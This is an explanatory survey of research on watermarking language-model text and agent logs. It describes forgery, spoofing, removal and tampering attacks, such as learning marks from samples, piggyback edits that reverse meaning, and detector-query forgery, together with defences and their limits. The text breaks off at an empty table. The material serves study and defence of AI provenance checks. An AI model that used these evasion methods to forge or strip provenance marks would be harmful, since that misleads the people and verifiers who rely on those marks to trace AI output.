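A verifier can run a second test on text that passes the first. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues showed in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2025) that learned forgeries leave detectable traces. A forger learns the watermark's rules well for word combinations that are common in the samples and poorly for rare ones, whereas the real embedder has the key and applies the rules equally well to both.

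Suppose a text has 800 tokens, half in common combinations and half in rare ones, and an unmarked text would be 50% green. If the forger reaches 70% green in the common half but only 50% in the rare half, the gap is about six standard errors. In a 200-token text, it would be about three. The verifier can use the key to measure this gap, but the forger can't see which words are wrong.

The test has to allow for differences within genuine text. Common combinations are often predictable, which leaves the watermark less room, so a genuine text may have fewer green tokens there than in its rarer combinations. The test is also less useful when the forger has little left to learn. A fixed green list is the same in every context, so it has no rare contexts for the forger to miss, and with any other list the forger can fill the gaps by collecting more samples. Aremu and colleagues write that statistical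 tests do not stop a capable attacker who collects many marked samples. One of the two papers they cite for this, the 2024 study by Jovanović and colleagues, came out before this test, so it can't settle how well the test works.

### Several keys, of which exactly one must match

Aremu and colleagues propose making forgery harder by having the provider pick one of r keys at random for each reply. The verifier tests all r keys and accepts a text only if exactly one matches. A genuine reply should match only the key that marked it. A forger who learns from replies marked with different keys picks up a mixture of marks, so the forged text tends to match several keys or none.

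They also calculate the best result for a blind forger, who can't tell which key marked which sample. Suppose the forged text matches each key with probability a, independently of the others. The probability that exactly one of the r keys matches is

r × a × (1 − a)^(r−1)

If a is too low, usually no key matches, and if it is too high, several do. The expression is largest at a = 1/r, where it equals

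(1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

This is 50% for two keys and 42% for four. Aremu and colleagues present 1/e, or about 37%, as the theoretical bound, but that is only the limit as the number of keys, r, grows.

As with monthly keys, the verifier has to make each test stricter. Keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% requires a rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/r) for each of the r tests.

| Keys | Best blind forger | Unmarked text accepted if each test stays at 1% | z needed for 1% overall | Text length relative to one key |
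|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 1% | 2.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.0% | 2.57 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 42% | 3.9% | 2.81 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 39% | 9.1% | 3.09 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 3.72 | 2.6 |

Beyond four keys, the bound barely improves, but each extra key still requires longer texts and more tests. Genuine text also fails if a second key matches by chance. With four keys and the stricter thresholds, this happens to about 0.75% of genuine texts.

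The largest reduction in successful forgeries, from 100% to 2% with four keys, was for an image watermark. For text, Aremu and colleagues tested four versions of the green list against an attacker with 10,000 samples. The attacker's success rate fell from 56–80% with one key to 15–26% with four. A provider who also switched randomly among the four versions could reduce it to 9% on one set of harmful prompts and 13% on the other.

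These text results are well below the 42% limit for four keys, partly because the forgers didn't adjust their attack to the defence. Aremu and colleagues didn't tell at least the attacker with the smaller model that several keys were in use. They explain that their forgers usually matched too many keys or too few. A forger who knew the rule could try to adjust the forgery's strength to make a match with exactly one key more likely.

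The bound also assumes that matches with different keys are independent. A forger who doesn't know which key marked each sample might still produce text that matches exactly one key, for instance by learning mainly from replies that happen to share a key. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026), which considers the same defence for a provider's watermarking policy, points out that hiding the key labels does not by itself make an attacker blind, and stresses that the bound applies to each attempt. If each attempt independently has a 42% chance of success, a forger has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

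Aremu and colleagues tested an attacker who can separate samples by key. They gave the attacker some samples labelled by key and trained a classifier to sort the rest. With 500 labelled samples per key, the classifier was right 77% of the time and 59% of forgeries passed. With 5,000 per key, its accuracy was 92% and the forgery rate levelled off at 65%. An attacker who only queries the model would not normally have such labels. But if a provider changes its key every month, the attacker can use the dates of replies to tell which ones share a key.

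The rule can also reject honest work. If a provider uses four keys, a student who combines two long replies has a 75% chance of including two different keys, and the verifier may then find both and reject the essay. Aremu and colleagues treat several matches as a sign of forgery, while *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* says that they do not prove forgery. The second view is safer, since people often combine several replies in one document.

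### Marks that look random without the key

Cryptography can provide a more fundamental defence by leaving no pattern for the attacker to count. A pseudorandom code is an error-correcting code whose output looks random to anyone without the key. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) defines this as indistinguishable from uniform randomness to an observer with limited computing power. The limit is needed because an observer with unlimited power could try every key.

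The embedder uses such a code to make the model's random choices. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%. The embedder writes "overcast" if the next bit of the code is 1 and "grey" if it is 0. If "overcast" instead has a probability of 70%, the embedder writes it whenever the bit is 1 and also 40% of the time when the bit is 0. "Overcast" still appears 70% of the time on average, but one such choice in five doesn't match the code. The verifier reads these mismatches as wrong bits, so the code has to tolerate errors.

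The bits look like ordinary random numbers to an attacker, so any frequency the attacker can feasibly compute comes out the same in marked and unmarked text, even if they collect millions of samples or see the same context repeatedly. This is a much stronger guarantee than being distortion-free, which covers only the average over keys.

Samples reveal nothing useful about the pattern, but each contains a valid mark, so the guarantee does not rule out copying. An attacker who can read the code bits from a genuine text may be able to embed the same bits in another text without understanding them, as with KeyBound's 16 scrambled bits. An attacker can also still make small edits to a genuine marked text.

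The proof also depends on an unproven assumption. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that researchers have built pseudorandom codes on the assumed hardness of learning parity with noise, the problem of finding a hidden rule about which bits add up to an even number when some bits are wrong. Cryptographers have studied this problem for a long time, and it seems hard for large enough inputs, but a text contains only a limited number of bits.

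In the most practical kind of pseudorandom code, the key is a list of small groups of positions, and the bits in each group normally add up to an even number in marked text. In unmarked text, about half the groups are even. If a fifth of the bits are wrong, a group of three is even about 61% of the time in marked text, and the average marked text reaches z = 4 with about 340 groups. However, a text with 1,000 positions has only about 166 million possible groups of three, which a computer can search easily. Larger groups are harder to find but much more sensitive to errors. At the same error rate, a group of eight is even only 50.8% of the time, so the verifier needs about 57,000 groups, and the text would need more than 57,000 positions for those groups to be independent.

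Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the first attacks on codes of this kind in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. They describe these as the only practical pseudorandom codes known. (LDPC stands for low-density parity-check, which means the code is built from such small groups.) They tested three attacks, which aim to detect or remove the mark, on models including DeepSeek and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

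Wang and colleagues conclude that existing watermarks of this type do not reach 128-bit security, the usual standard, under which the best attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The main obstacle is the limits of the generating models, such as a language model's maximum output length. The attacks Wang and colleagues describe do not forge text, but if an outsider can detect the mark, the guarantee that samples reveal nothing about it fails at those output lengths.

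## Can genuine marked text be altered and still pass?

An attacker can put a provider's mark on a false statement by changing a few words in one genuine marked text, without guessing keys or collecting samples. The verifier only measures how well the tokens fit the key, so a test that tolerates harmless edits also tolerates edits that reverse the meaning. Pang, Hu and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024). They argue that any robust watermark is vulnerable to it, because changing a single word can make a whole text false or harmful.

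### One "not" in a thousand tokens

Suppose a chatbot writes a 1,000-token leaflet about a medicine. Its watermark is a green list with γ = 0.25, and the last two tokens determine the list. An attacker changes "is safe for children" to "is not safe for children". The inserted "not" changes the context of the two tokens after it. If both were green and are now red, the green count G falls by 2. The standard deviation of the count is √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 13.7, so z falls by

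2 / 13.7 ≈ 0.15

The extra token itself changes z by at most about 0.05. A leaflet that scored 10 now scores about 9.85, and it would take about 40 more such edits to lower the score to a threshold of 4.

Pang and colleagues give the general limit on how much replacing one word can change z. If h preceding tokens determine the list, the replacement can change the colours of h + 1 tokens, so z moves by at most (h + 1)/√(γ(1−γ)T). This limit shrinks as the text length T grows.

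They also calculate how much new material an attacker can add when the green list is fixed. Added words are green at the same rate as any unmarked text, so on average they don't change the excess of green tokens, but they do increase the standard deviation. Adding s tokens to a text of T tokens lowers the average score to z√(T/(T+s)). This stays above a threshold τ as long as

s/T ≤ (z² − τ²)/τ²

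If a marked 200-token text scores 8 and the threshold is 4, an attacker can add 600 tokens and the text will still pass. Three-quarters of the result would be the attacker's words.

In their main experiment, Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 falsify marked passages by changing only a few words. About 94% of the altered passages still scored above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 to be fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning. They reported a success rate above 90%, but if the two results are independent, only about 87% of the altered passages met both conditions.

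One passage said that people had used computers for just over 70 years and that an early machine, ENIAC, was 1,000 times faster than other calculators. An edit changed these claims to 700 years and 1,000 times slower, and changed a date from 1945 to 1445. The z-score fell from 4.93 to 4.36, which is a loss of four green tokens in a 200-token passage with γ = 0.5.

The ordinary score also does little to reveal alterations. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* tested whether it could separate altered from intact marked text for four existing watermarks, including SynthID-Text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the score detected no more than 23.1% of the altered texts for any watermark.

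### Detectors that answer every question

An attacker with unlimited access to a detector can forge a watermark without starting from a marked text. Pang and colleagues consider a public service that returns a score for any text. The attacker writes with their own model and chooses words that raise the score. In tests on three watermarks, 85% to 98% of the resulting texts passed, and the attack took about three queries per token. Choosing words that lower the score removed the mark in at least 96% of cases.

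Even with a limit of 100 queries a day, a 200-token forgery would take only about six days. Pang and colleagues recommend such limits, along with watching for unusual query patterns and checking users' identities, since an attacker could otherwise open many accounts.

One tested defence adds enough random noise to each score to hide the effect of changing one token. The service derives the noise from the text and a secret key, so resubmitting the same text returns the same noise and the attacker can't average it away. The defence reduced the forgery attack's success rate on a green list from 98% to zero, and the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2%.

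Accuracy alone does not show how much adding noise to the score increases false positives. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5 and one token of context, replacing one token changes z by at most 0.28. Noise four times that size raises the standard deviation of unmarked texts' scores from 1 to about 1.5. At a threshold of 4, about 1 unmarked text in 250 then passes as marked, instead of 1 in 32,000. The provider would have to raise the threshold to about 6 to restore the old rate.

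Pang and colleagues concede that noise is less effective against watermark removal, and that an attacker could still learn something by changing several tokens at once. The noise doesn't protect against the altered leaflet, because that attacker doesn't need to query the detector.

### A signature inside the text

*No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024), a summary for general readers, suggests digital signatures as a remedy, though they make the watermark less robust. A digital signature uses a signing key, which the provider keeps secret, and a checking key, which it publishes. To sign a message, software computes a short hash of it and combines the hash with the signing key to produce the signature, a string of bits. Anyone with the checking key can confirm that the signature belongs to that exact message. Without the signing key, producing a valid signature for a new message is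 infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid ones.

A signature attached to a file is easily lost, so Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, put it into the wording:

1. The model writes a short opening as usual.
2. The software hashes the opening, signs the hash and scrambles the signature so that its bits look random.
3. The model drafts the next few words. If a public hash of the draft gives the next bit of the signature, the software keeps the draft, and otherwise the model tries again.
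4. The software repeats step 3 until the text contains the whole signature.

Suppose the next bit is 1. If the model drafts "the sky was grey" and it hashes to 0, the software discards it. The model then writes "clouds covered the sky", which hashes to 1, so the software keeps it. About half of all drafts fit, so each bit takes two attempts on average. A verifier hashes the same stretches of text, unscrambles the resulting bits and checks them against the opening.

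The software first adds an error-correcting code to the signature, so it can accept a few wrong bits where the model has almost no choice of words.

Fairoze and colleagues prove that nobody without the signing key can mark entirely new text, even with the checking key and many marked samples. Publishing the detector therefore doesn't help a forger. With a public detector, a patient can check a medical summary without showing it to the provider, and a court doesn't have to trust the detector of a company accused of producing harmful text. Publishing the checking key does make the mark easier to remove, as publishing any key that reads the mark would.

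The proof doesn't cover text that copies a stretch as long as the signed opening, which was only 16 or 32 characters in the experiments. The words that carry the signature are not signed, and the hash that reads them is public, so someone could keep the opening and replace those words with others that carry the same signature bits. Signing a longer opening protects more of the text, but not the words that follow it.

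### Long signatures and exact words

The signatures in these experiments had 328 bits, or 360 with error correction. At one bit per 16 characters, a 328-bit signature takes about 5,250 characters. Fairoze and colleagues report lengths of about 1,000 tokens for their more compact settings and 2,000 for a looser one. A presence test with a threshold of 4 needs only about 110 tokens when every choice is even.

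Standard signatures are longer still. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, list the sizes needed for 128-bit security and expect no drastic reduction soon. The last column applies the earlier limit of 0.28 bits per token:

| Signature scheme | Bits | Fewest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BLS | 384 | about 1,400 |
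| ECDSA | 512 | about 1,800 |
| RSA | 3,072 | about 11,000 |

A signature also breaks under harmless edits, because correcting a typo in the signed words or switching from British to American spelling changes the hash completely. When a text carries several signatures in a row, the 2023 proof guarantees a surviving signature only if an unbroken stretch of twice the usual length remains, or about 2,000 tokens at the compact settings. One small edit in every signed unit removes all the signatures.

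A signature can fail even when nobody has edited the text. *Bileve* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines a signature with an ordinary statistical mark, so that the verifier can still trace a text after the signature breaks. The signature covers the model's tokens, but software that reads the finished text may split it into different tokens. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering* reports that, with Bileve's published code, the signature failed on 91.1% of unmodified texts. Every text passed when the verifier had the original tokens. Fairoze and colleagues avoid this problem by hashing characters rather than tokens.

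Error correction can repair the bits of the signature but not the signed words. It also lets an attacker alter some of the words that carry those bits and still pass, just as tolerating errors lets more unmarked text pass. Zhou and colleagues advise against using error correction to make signatures more robust.

Providers who only want outsiders to trust their test have shorter alternatives. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) adds a zero-knowledge proof to an ordinary watermark test, which shows that the detector ran correctly with the secret key without revealing the key. *VOW* (2026) also hides the text from the provider. Both can show that the provider reported the result honestly, but an honest test would still find the mark in the altered leaflet. *DHMark* (2026), another publicly checkable design, claims only that a text contains evidence the issuer authorised, not that the whole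 document is untampered.

### Why a robust public mark is hard to build

The 2025 paper by Fairoze and colleagues asks whether a watermark can survive ordinary changes, resist forgery and let anyone check it. It concerns images, where the ordinary changes include cropping and compression. The researchers prove that such a watermark exists if three components do:

- a secure digital signature
- a watermark that survives ordinary changes and has room for several hundred bits or more
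- an embedding function, which turns an image into a list of numbers that stays nearly the same when the image changes slightly, and for which nobody can find two different-looking images with matching numbers

The embedder computes numbers from the image, signs them instead of the exact pixels, and hides both the numbers and the signature in the image. The verifier checks the signature, then recomputes the numbers and compares them with the hidden ones. A compressed copy passes because its numbers have barely changed. To forge the mark, an attacker would have to forge the signature or find a different image with matching numbers.

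The proof is sound, but today's embedding functions don't meet the third condition. Because the detector is public, an attacker has the embedding model and can search for tiny pixel changes that produce wrong similarity scores. The researchers tested several models on pairs of images that showed either the same picture or different ones. Without an attack, the best version of a model called SSCD scored a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching pair 98.6% of the time. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, this fell to 5.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

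A stronger model, DINOv2, held up better, and more accurate models tended to be somewhat harder to fool. This makes the researchers cautiously hopeful, but they used a standard attack and expect one designed for a particular model to do more damage.

They consider payload size a smaller obstacle. One public image watermark they cite supports at most 200 bits, which is less than the shortest signature in the table. It could instead carry a reference to a database that stores the rest, but the verifier would then depend on the database being available.

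Text embeddings have a similar weakness, even without a deliberate search. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) notes that standard sentence-embedding models often miss large changes in meaning caused by small edits. The two versions of the leaflet share nearly all their words, so a signature over such an embedding could easily be valid for both.

### Signatures that allow small changes

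Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, reply that the conflict between robustness and unforgeability can be avoided by defining similarity differently. They replace the embedding function with a property-preserving hash. Anyone can tell from the hashes of two equally long strings whether the strings differ in only a few places, and it is infeasible to find two strings for which the hashes give the wrong answer.

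Lin and colleagues' embedder divides the text into blocks. It hashes each block, signs the hash and hides both in the next block. The verifier extracts the hash and signature, checks the signature and compares the signed hash with the hash of the preceding block. A block still passes if a few of its bits have changed, but fails if it differs in many places. They prove that any text that passes is close to something the provider's model wrote, except possibly in its last block, which has no later block to carry its signature.

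Closeness here means the number of changed bits, regardless of meaning. If an attacker replaces "safe" with "risky" and each word is one token, the leaflet still passes, and the definition of unforgeability doesn't count it as a forgery. Inserting "not" may make the leaflet fail, but only because it shifts everything after it out of position, as inserting a harmless "very" would. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses many kinds of edits and think signatures that allow insertions and deletions are within reach.

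Lin and colleagues' more useful answer to altered meaning is to let the verifier reconstruct the original block from a slightly changed copy, which the hash also makes possible. A verifier who found "safe" in one version and "risky" in the other could see that someone had reversed the claim. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single rule for how close two texts must be can settle every question of attribution, so they leave the final judgement to whoever reads the two versions.

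This scheme again requires long text. The signed hash grows in proportion to the block it covers, and the block that carries it must be longer than the signature. With a secret checking key, the scheme can tolerate a fixed share of wrong bits, but with a public key, which lets anyone check the mark, that share shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer. The construction comes with proofs but no experiments, so the number of tokens it would need in practice is unknown. For images, Lin and colleagues concede that counting changed pixel bits is a poor measure of similarity and that the better alternatives may be impractical.

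### Flagging altered text

A provider that keeps the test private can try to detect alterations without using a signature. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) makes the keyed choices depend on meaning and sentiment, so that an edit that turns praise into abuse should destroy the mark. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) object in *DualGuard* that the altered text then tests as unmarked, so the verifier can't tell that anyone tampered with it.

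*DualGuard* trains two signals that agree on harmless text and diverge on malicious text. A large divergence suggests an attack, and the pattern of marked tokens helps show whether the malicious passage came from the model or from a later edit. In one test on news text, the method caught 82% of altered texts at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but only 35% at a rate of 5%. It looks for malicious content, so it might miss a wrong date or dosage.

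Cocktail, the watermark in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering*, is designed to detect any change in wording, whether or not the meaning changes. It divides the rounds of tournament sampling between two keys. Choices under the first key depend on the preceding token, so their signal survives editing. The second key's choices depend on all the preceding text, so changing one word spoils their signal from that point on. The verifier reports the text as intact if both keys' scores are high, and as tampered with if only the first key's score is high.

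To avoid false alarms over formatting, Cocktail ignores capitalization, extra spaces and invisible characters, and treats look-alike letters as the same. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 89.5% to 100% of altered texts. The robust signal gets fewer rounds than an ordinary watermark, but with four-fifths of the rounds it survived paraphrasing about as well as SynthID-Text. A forger who learns the robust signal from samples would still lack the fragile one, so the researchers expect the verifier to report such forgeries as tampered.

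Cocktail doesn't distinguish a reversed claim from a corrected typo. The tests used heavier edits than adding a single "not", such as replacing 5% or 10% of the tokens. A "not" added halfway through the leaflet would preserve about half of the fragile signal. If the false claim came in the last sentence, nearly all of the signal would survive, and the verifier would probably report the leaflet as intact.

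## How is a record of an agent's actions verified?

An agent that buys a plane ticket leaves a log of the tools it called, the replies it received and the steps it chose. If the purchase is disputed, a text watermark is usually no help, because the software converts the model's sentences into tool calls and the watermarked words are lost. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms in which 82.8% exposed only the final actions.

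The agent's choice of action can carry a watermark instead. When an agent could reasonably take several next steps, a keyed random number can determine which one it takes.

Logs offer much less room for a watermark than text does. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.4 usable decisions per task on ToolBench and 23 to 25 on ALFWorld, a text game in which agents do household chores, while even a short essay has hundreds of tokens. An agent may also have only a few options at each step, and often only one makes sense. Entries go missing when a program crashes or a platform filters its logs. Biasing an agent's choices can also do more damage than biasing words in text, since one wrong tool call may derail the rest of the task.

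*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) instead describes a way to insert extra actions into logs that people share as training data, so that the logs' owner can recognise models trained on them.

### Favouring some actions

*Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, first released in 2025, that works much like a green list. In each round, the agent's language model gives a probability to every action on a fixed list. The key and the round number determine a few favoured actions, which the software and the verifier treat like green tokens.

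The experiment simulated social media users who could like, bookmark, share, comment, browse or download. Each run had 50 rounds, and the test assumed that an unmarked agent would choose a favoured action half the time. The published z-scores correspond to 39 to 42 favoured actions in marked runs and 25 to 30 in unmarked ones. A z-score threshold of 2 detected every marked run with no false positives.

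The true share of favoured actions in unmarked runs may still be above 50%. The 12 unmarked runs averaged 27.7 favoured actions, and an average that high would occur only about once in 200 times if the true share were 50%. All 12 runs used the same key, which may have favoured popular actions too often. If the true share is 55%, about 8% of unmarked logs would pass, instead of the 1.6% given by the binomial formula.

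### Hiding bits without changing the odds

AgentMark, by Huang and colleagues, leaves the agent's listed probabilities unchanged. Their example is an agent that is buying a ticket and gives these probabilities for its next step: Search 40%, Book 25%, Pay 15%, Check-in 12% and Modify 8%. The software converts this list into groups of equally likely actions:

| Group | Chance of drawing the group |
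|---|---|
| Search | 15% |
| Search, Book | 20% |
| Search, Book, Pay | 9% |
| Search, Book, Pay, Check-in | 16% |
| All five | 40% |

The chance of drawing a group is its size times the drop in probability from its last member to the next action on the list. For Search and Book, that is 2 × (25% − 15%) = 20%. The embedder then chooses an action:

1. The secret key and the context of the step produce a random number, here 0.62. The first four groups cover the range up to 0.60, so this selects the group of all five.
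2. The next two payload bits are 01. The embedder scrambles them with two keyed bits, 11, which gives 10, or 2 in ordinary numbers.
3. A second keyed random number shifts the position by one, from 2 to 3. Counting from zero, the action at position 3 is Check-in.

The verifier uses the key and the logged context to rebuild the same group and shift, then works backwards from Check-in to the bits 01.

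The unmarked agent would check in before paying as often as the marked one, although the choice seems odd. Check-in belongs to the last two groups, so its probability is 16%/4 + 40%/5 = 12%, the same as on the original list.

A group of one action carries no bits, a group of two carries one, and a group of five carries two or three. This step would carry about 1.6 bits on average, out of 2.1 bits of entropy.

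Huang and colleagues compared AgentMark with a mark that favours some actions, using the model DeepSeek-Chat. The table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed:

| Tasks | No watermark | AgentMark | Favoured actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard | 89.5% | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 96.8% | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| ToolBench | 59.9% | 59.7% | 58.5% |

On the standard ALFWorld tasks, agents with favoured actions also needed about 26 steps to succeed, compared with 20 without a watermark. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, AgentMark's success rate on these tasks was 67.8%, compared with 70.6% without the mark. With 420 attempts, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

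The agents compared in these results all list a probability for each option, which an ordinary agent doesn't do. Agents that acted without writing a list completed 83.1% of the standard ALFWorld tasks. Writing the list may have helped the others by making them consider each option. AgentMark preserves the listed probabilities, but asking for the list can itself change what the agent does.

### How many tasks a payload needs

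With 14 surplus bits, about one unmarked log in 16,000 passes an any-payload rule. An 8-bit payload then needs 22 embedded bits and a 128-bit payload needs 142. AgentMark's measured capacities give the number of tasks this takes:

| Model and benchmark | Bits per task | Tasks for 8-bit payload | Tasks for 128-bit payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat, ALFWorld | 25.5 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, ToolBench | 4.9 | 4.5 | 29 |
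| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ALFWorld | 80.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ToolBench | 2.1 | 10 | 68 |

An 8-bit identifier is therefore practical for an agent that does chores in ALFWorld, but a 128-bit identifier on ToolBench would require dozens of logs from the same owner. Under a named-payload rule, all 22 bits of the shorter version count as evidence, so about one in four million unmarked logs would pass.

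The number of bits carried varies widely around these averages. With DeepSeek-Chat, the simplest kinds of ALFWorld task carried about 14 bits, and tasks with two objects carried about 37. In *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran AgentMark's code on pools of 20 ToolBench logs. A pool could carry between 14 and 112 bits, with an average of 78, or 3.9 per log. Only 23 of the 30 pools had room for a 64-bit payload.

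### When someone rewords the log

AgentMark's verifier needs the observations, which are the replies and pages the agent saw. To test what happens when only a reworded version survives, Huang and colleagues reworded the observations in 134 ALFWorld tasks and asked the agent for its probabilities again. The agent chose the same action in 49% of steps, and the embedded bits matched in only 17%.

The loss in practice could be even larger. Ji and colleagues found that the released test script kept each step's key fixed. The script therefore measured how rewording changed the agent's probabilities, but not how rewording changed the keyed random numbers.

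Huang and colleagues argue that a verifier could still combine the steps that survive. But it would need a way to recognise them, because a single wrong bit usually makes AgentMark's consistency check fail.

Renaming the tools can also damage the mark. In Ji and colleagues' test, AgentMark's 64-bit payload was readable in 77% of the original pools and in none after renaming. For a 16-bit payload, the share fell from 97% to 63%.

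### When entries are missing

In Agent Guide, the round number determines the favoured actions, so one missing entry can ruin the rest of the test. If the tenth of 50 entries is missing, the verifier checks the last 40 entries against the favoured actions for the wrong round.

SeqWM, the scheme of An and colleagues, uses the key and the last three actions, instead of the round number, to determine eight lists of favoured actions. The more lists an action is on, the more the embedder raises its probability. The verifier takes every run of four consecutive actions and counts how many of the eight lists determined by the first three contain the fourth. A missing entry can affect at most four of these runs.

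SeqWM has no payload and changes the agent's probabilities considerably. Before favouring any action, the software raises every probability below 20% to that level, and it later rescales them all to total 100%. If one of ten actions has a probability of 91% and the others 1% each, raising and rescaling alone reduce the likeliest action's probability to 34%. An and colleagues report that their agents remained useful, but the 20% minimum looks risky for a task with only one sensible next step.

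TRACE deals with someone who edits the log on purpose. Gao and colleagues consider a reseller that licenses an agent, offers it under another name and keeps the logs for billing. A digital signature on the log would not help, since the reseller can delete the signature. TRACE therefore puts two marks in the log:

- **Choice of action.** The embedder picks actions by Gumbel sampling, using a key and the actions recorded for the previous step. Each step scores 1 on average in unmarked logs and at least 1 + H/2 in marked ones, where H is the entropy of the choice in nats. With the ticket agent's probabilities, the average would be about 2.2.
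- **Number of records.** A second key and the step's position determine whether the log contains one or two records after the decision. The additional record only repeats information that is already there.

The first mark survived the deletion of 70% of the observation records when all the decisions were kept, though its z-score fell from 11.3 to 4.1. It failed when a language model replaced the recorded actions with other plausible ones, which left its score at −3.5. Deletion destroys the second mark, but rewriting doesn't change the number of records, so its score stayed at 14.3 after the actions were replaced.

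A reseller who both rewrites and deletes can remove both marks. The additional records are easy to delete because they contain nothing the customer needs. Gao and colleagues rely on an audit that compares the reseller's log with what the agent executed. This helps only if the auditor has a separate record of the execution.

### Comparing the real key with random ones

Repetition causes false positives in logs, as it does in text. An and colleagues reject the binomial formula because agents repeat routines and SeqWM's runs of four overlap.

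They instead test the same log with many random keys. Repetition affects the scores under all keys in the same way, so it doesn't give the real key an advantage. If b of M random keys score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (M + 1)

With 999 random keys, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,000, however strong the mark is. An unmarked log has no connection to the real key, so each of the 1,000 keys is equally likely to score highest, and the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so by luck. Leaving out the added 1 would give a p-value of zero, which would wrongly imply that an unmarked log could never produce this result. To support a p-value of one in a million, the verifier needs at least 999,999 random keys.

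An and colleagues tested SeqWM with three models on each of three benchmarks, comparing the real key with 1,000 random keys. In eight of the nine cases the p-value was 0.001, so the real key scored better than every random one. In the ninth it was 0.010, at their threshold.

Even a randomly chosen key can be biased if it is used for a long time, for example if it happens to favour a common routine. Changing the key with every log would avoid this.

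### A new key for every session

AgentAnchor, which Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, makes the key depend on a session number. The number is public, has 128 bits and must be new for each task. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It uses the agent's own model to calculate a probability for every allowed action, and records these probabilities in the log.
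2. It sorts the current observation and the two before it into four broad clusters by meaning. It combines the three cluster labels with the secret key and the session number to produce a step key.
3. The step key and the three most likely actions select some of the owner's eight payload bits. The step carries their parity, as in AgentMark.
4. The step key splits the allowed actions into two groups with roughly equal total probability, one for parity 0 and one for parity 1.
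5. The software tilts the probabilities towards the correct group and draws an action.

The clusters help the mark survive rewording, because a reworded observation usually keeps its meaning and therefore its cluster. After moderate paraphrasing, 91% of the step keys were unchanged. The software skips steps where the third and fourth most likely actions are so close in probability that a tiny change in the logged values could swap their order.

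The tilt is strong. It can shift the agent's probabilities by up to 0.4 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If both groups start at 50%, the correct group can rise to about 91%. Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that the marked agent performs its tasks as well as the original.

To check a log, the verifier recomputes the step keys, parities and tilted probabilities. For each of the 256 possible payloads, it calculates how likely the logged actions would have been. It can then apply either of two rules:

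- Under a named-payload rule, it compares the claimed owner's score under the real key with the same payload's score under random keys.
- Under an any-payload rule, it compares the best of the 256 scores under the real key with the best of 256 under each random key. This allows for the search, so the verifier needs no further correction for the number of payloads.

Both rules require a p-value of at most 0.001. The verifier must also abstain from naming an owner if the surviving steps don't determine all eight payload bits, or if two payloads tie for the best score. If the session number is missing or inconsistent, it abstains altogether.

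### Single logs and pools

Rahaman and colleagues tested AgentAnchor on ALFWorld and on a simulated online shop called WebShop. They used one language model and 1,999 random keys:

| Benchmark | Single logs that passed for the named owner | Single logs traced to the right owner | Pools of five traced to the right owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 10 of 10 |
| WebShop | 17 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 6 of 6 |

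The verifier traced no marked log to the wrong owner and accepted no unmarked log. The 80 single unmarked logs show only that the false-positive rate is probably below about 4%. The claim that it is at most 0.1% depends on the argument about ranking random keys.

WebShop logs contain less evidence because the agent writes its search queries without using the key. Only 59% of steps carried a bit, compared with 75% on ALFWorld. Pooling logs solves this if they come from the same owner, but six successful pools are too few to establish a high success rate.

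Deleting steps from a log hinders verification more than paraphrasing does. In a test using 999 random keys, 46 of 50 ALFWorld logs passed for the named owner before any edits, and 44 passed after moderate paraphrasing. With 30% of the steps deleted, only 13 passed, and no individual log could be traced without a named owner, though eight of the ten pools still could. Renaming the actions or removing the session number reduced every count to zero.

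### Forging a log

An attacker may be able to learn the mark by studying samples, as with text watermarks. Rahaman and colleagues gave an attacker up to 200 logs carrying one owner's mark. The attacker estimated which actions the key favoured in each situation, then changed the actions in 50 unmarked logs to match.

When the forged logs had fresh session numbers, 1 of the 50 passed as the named owner's, and none passed the any-payload rule. When the attacker had already seen the same session numbers in the samples, 44 passed as the named owner's, and 25 were traced to that owner when no owner was named. The session number therefore provides nearly all the protection against forgery.

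The researchers also replayed the logs with other kinds of step key and kept the rest of the method the same:

| What determines the step key, besides the secret | Forgeries accepted | Genuine logs accepted |
|---|---|---|
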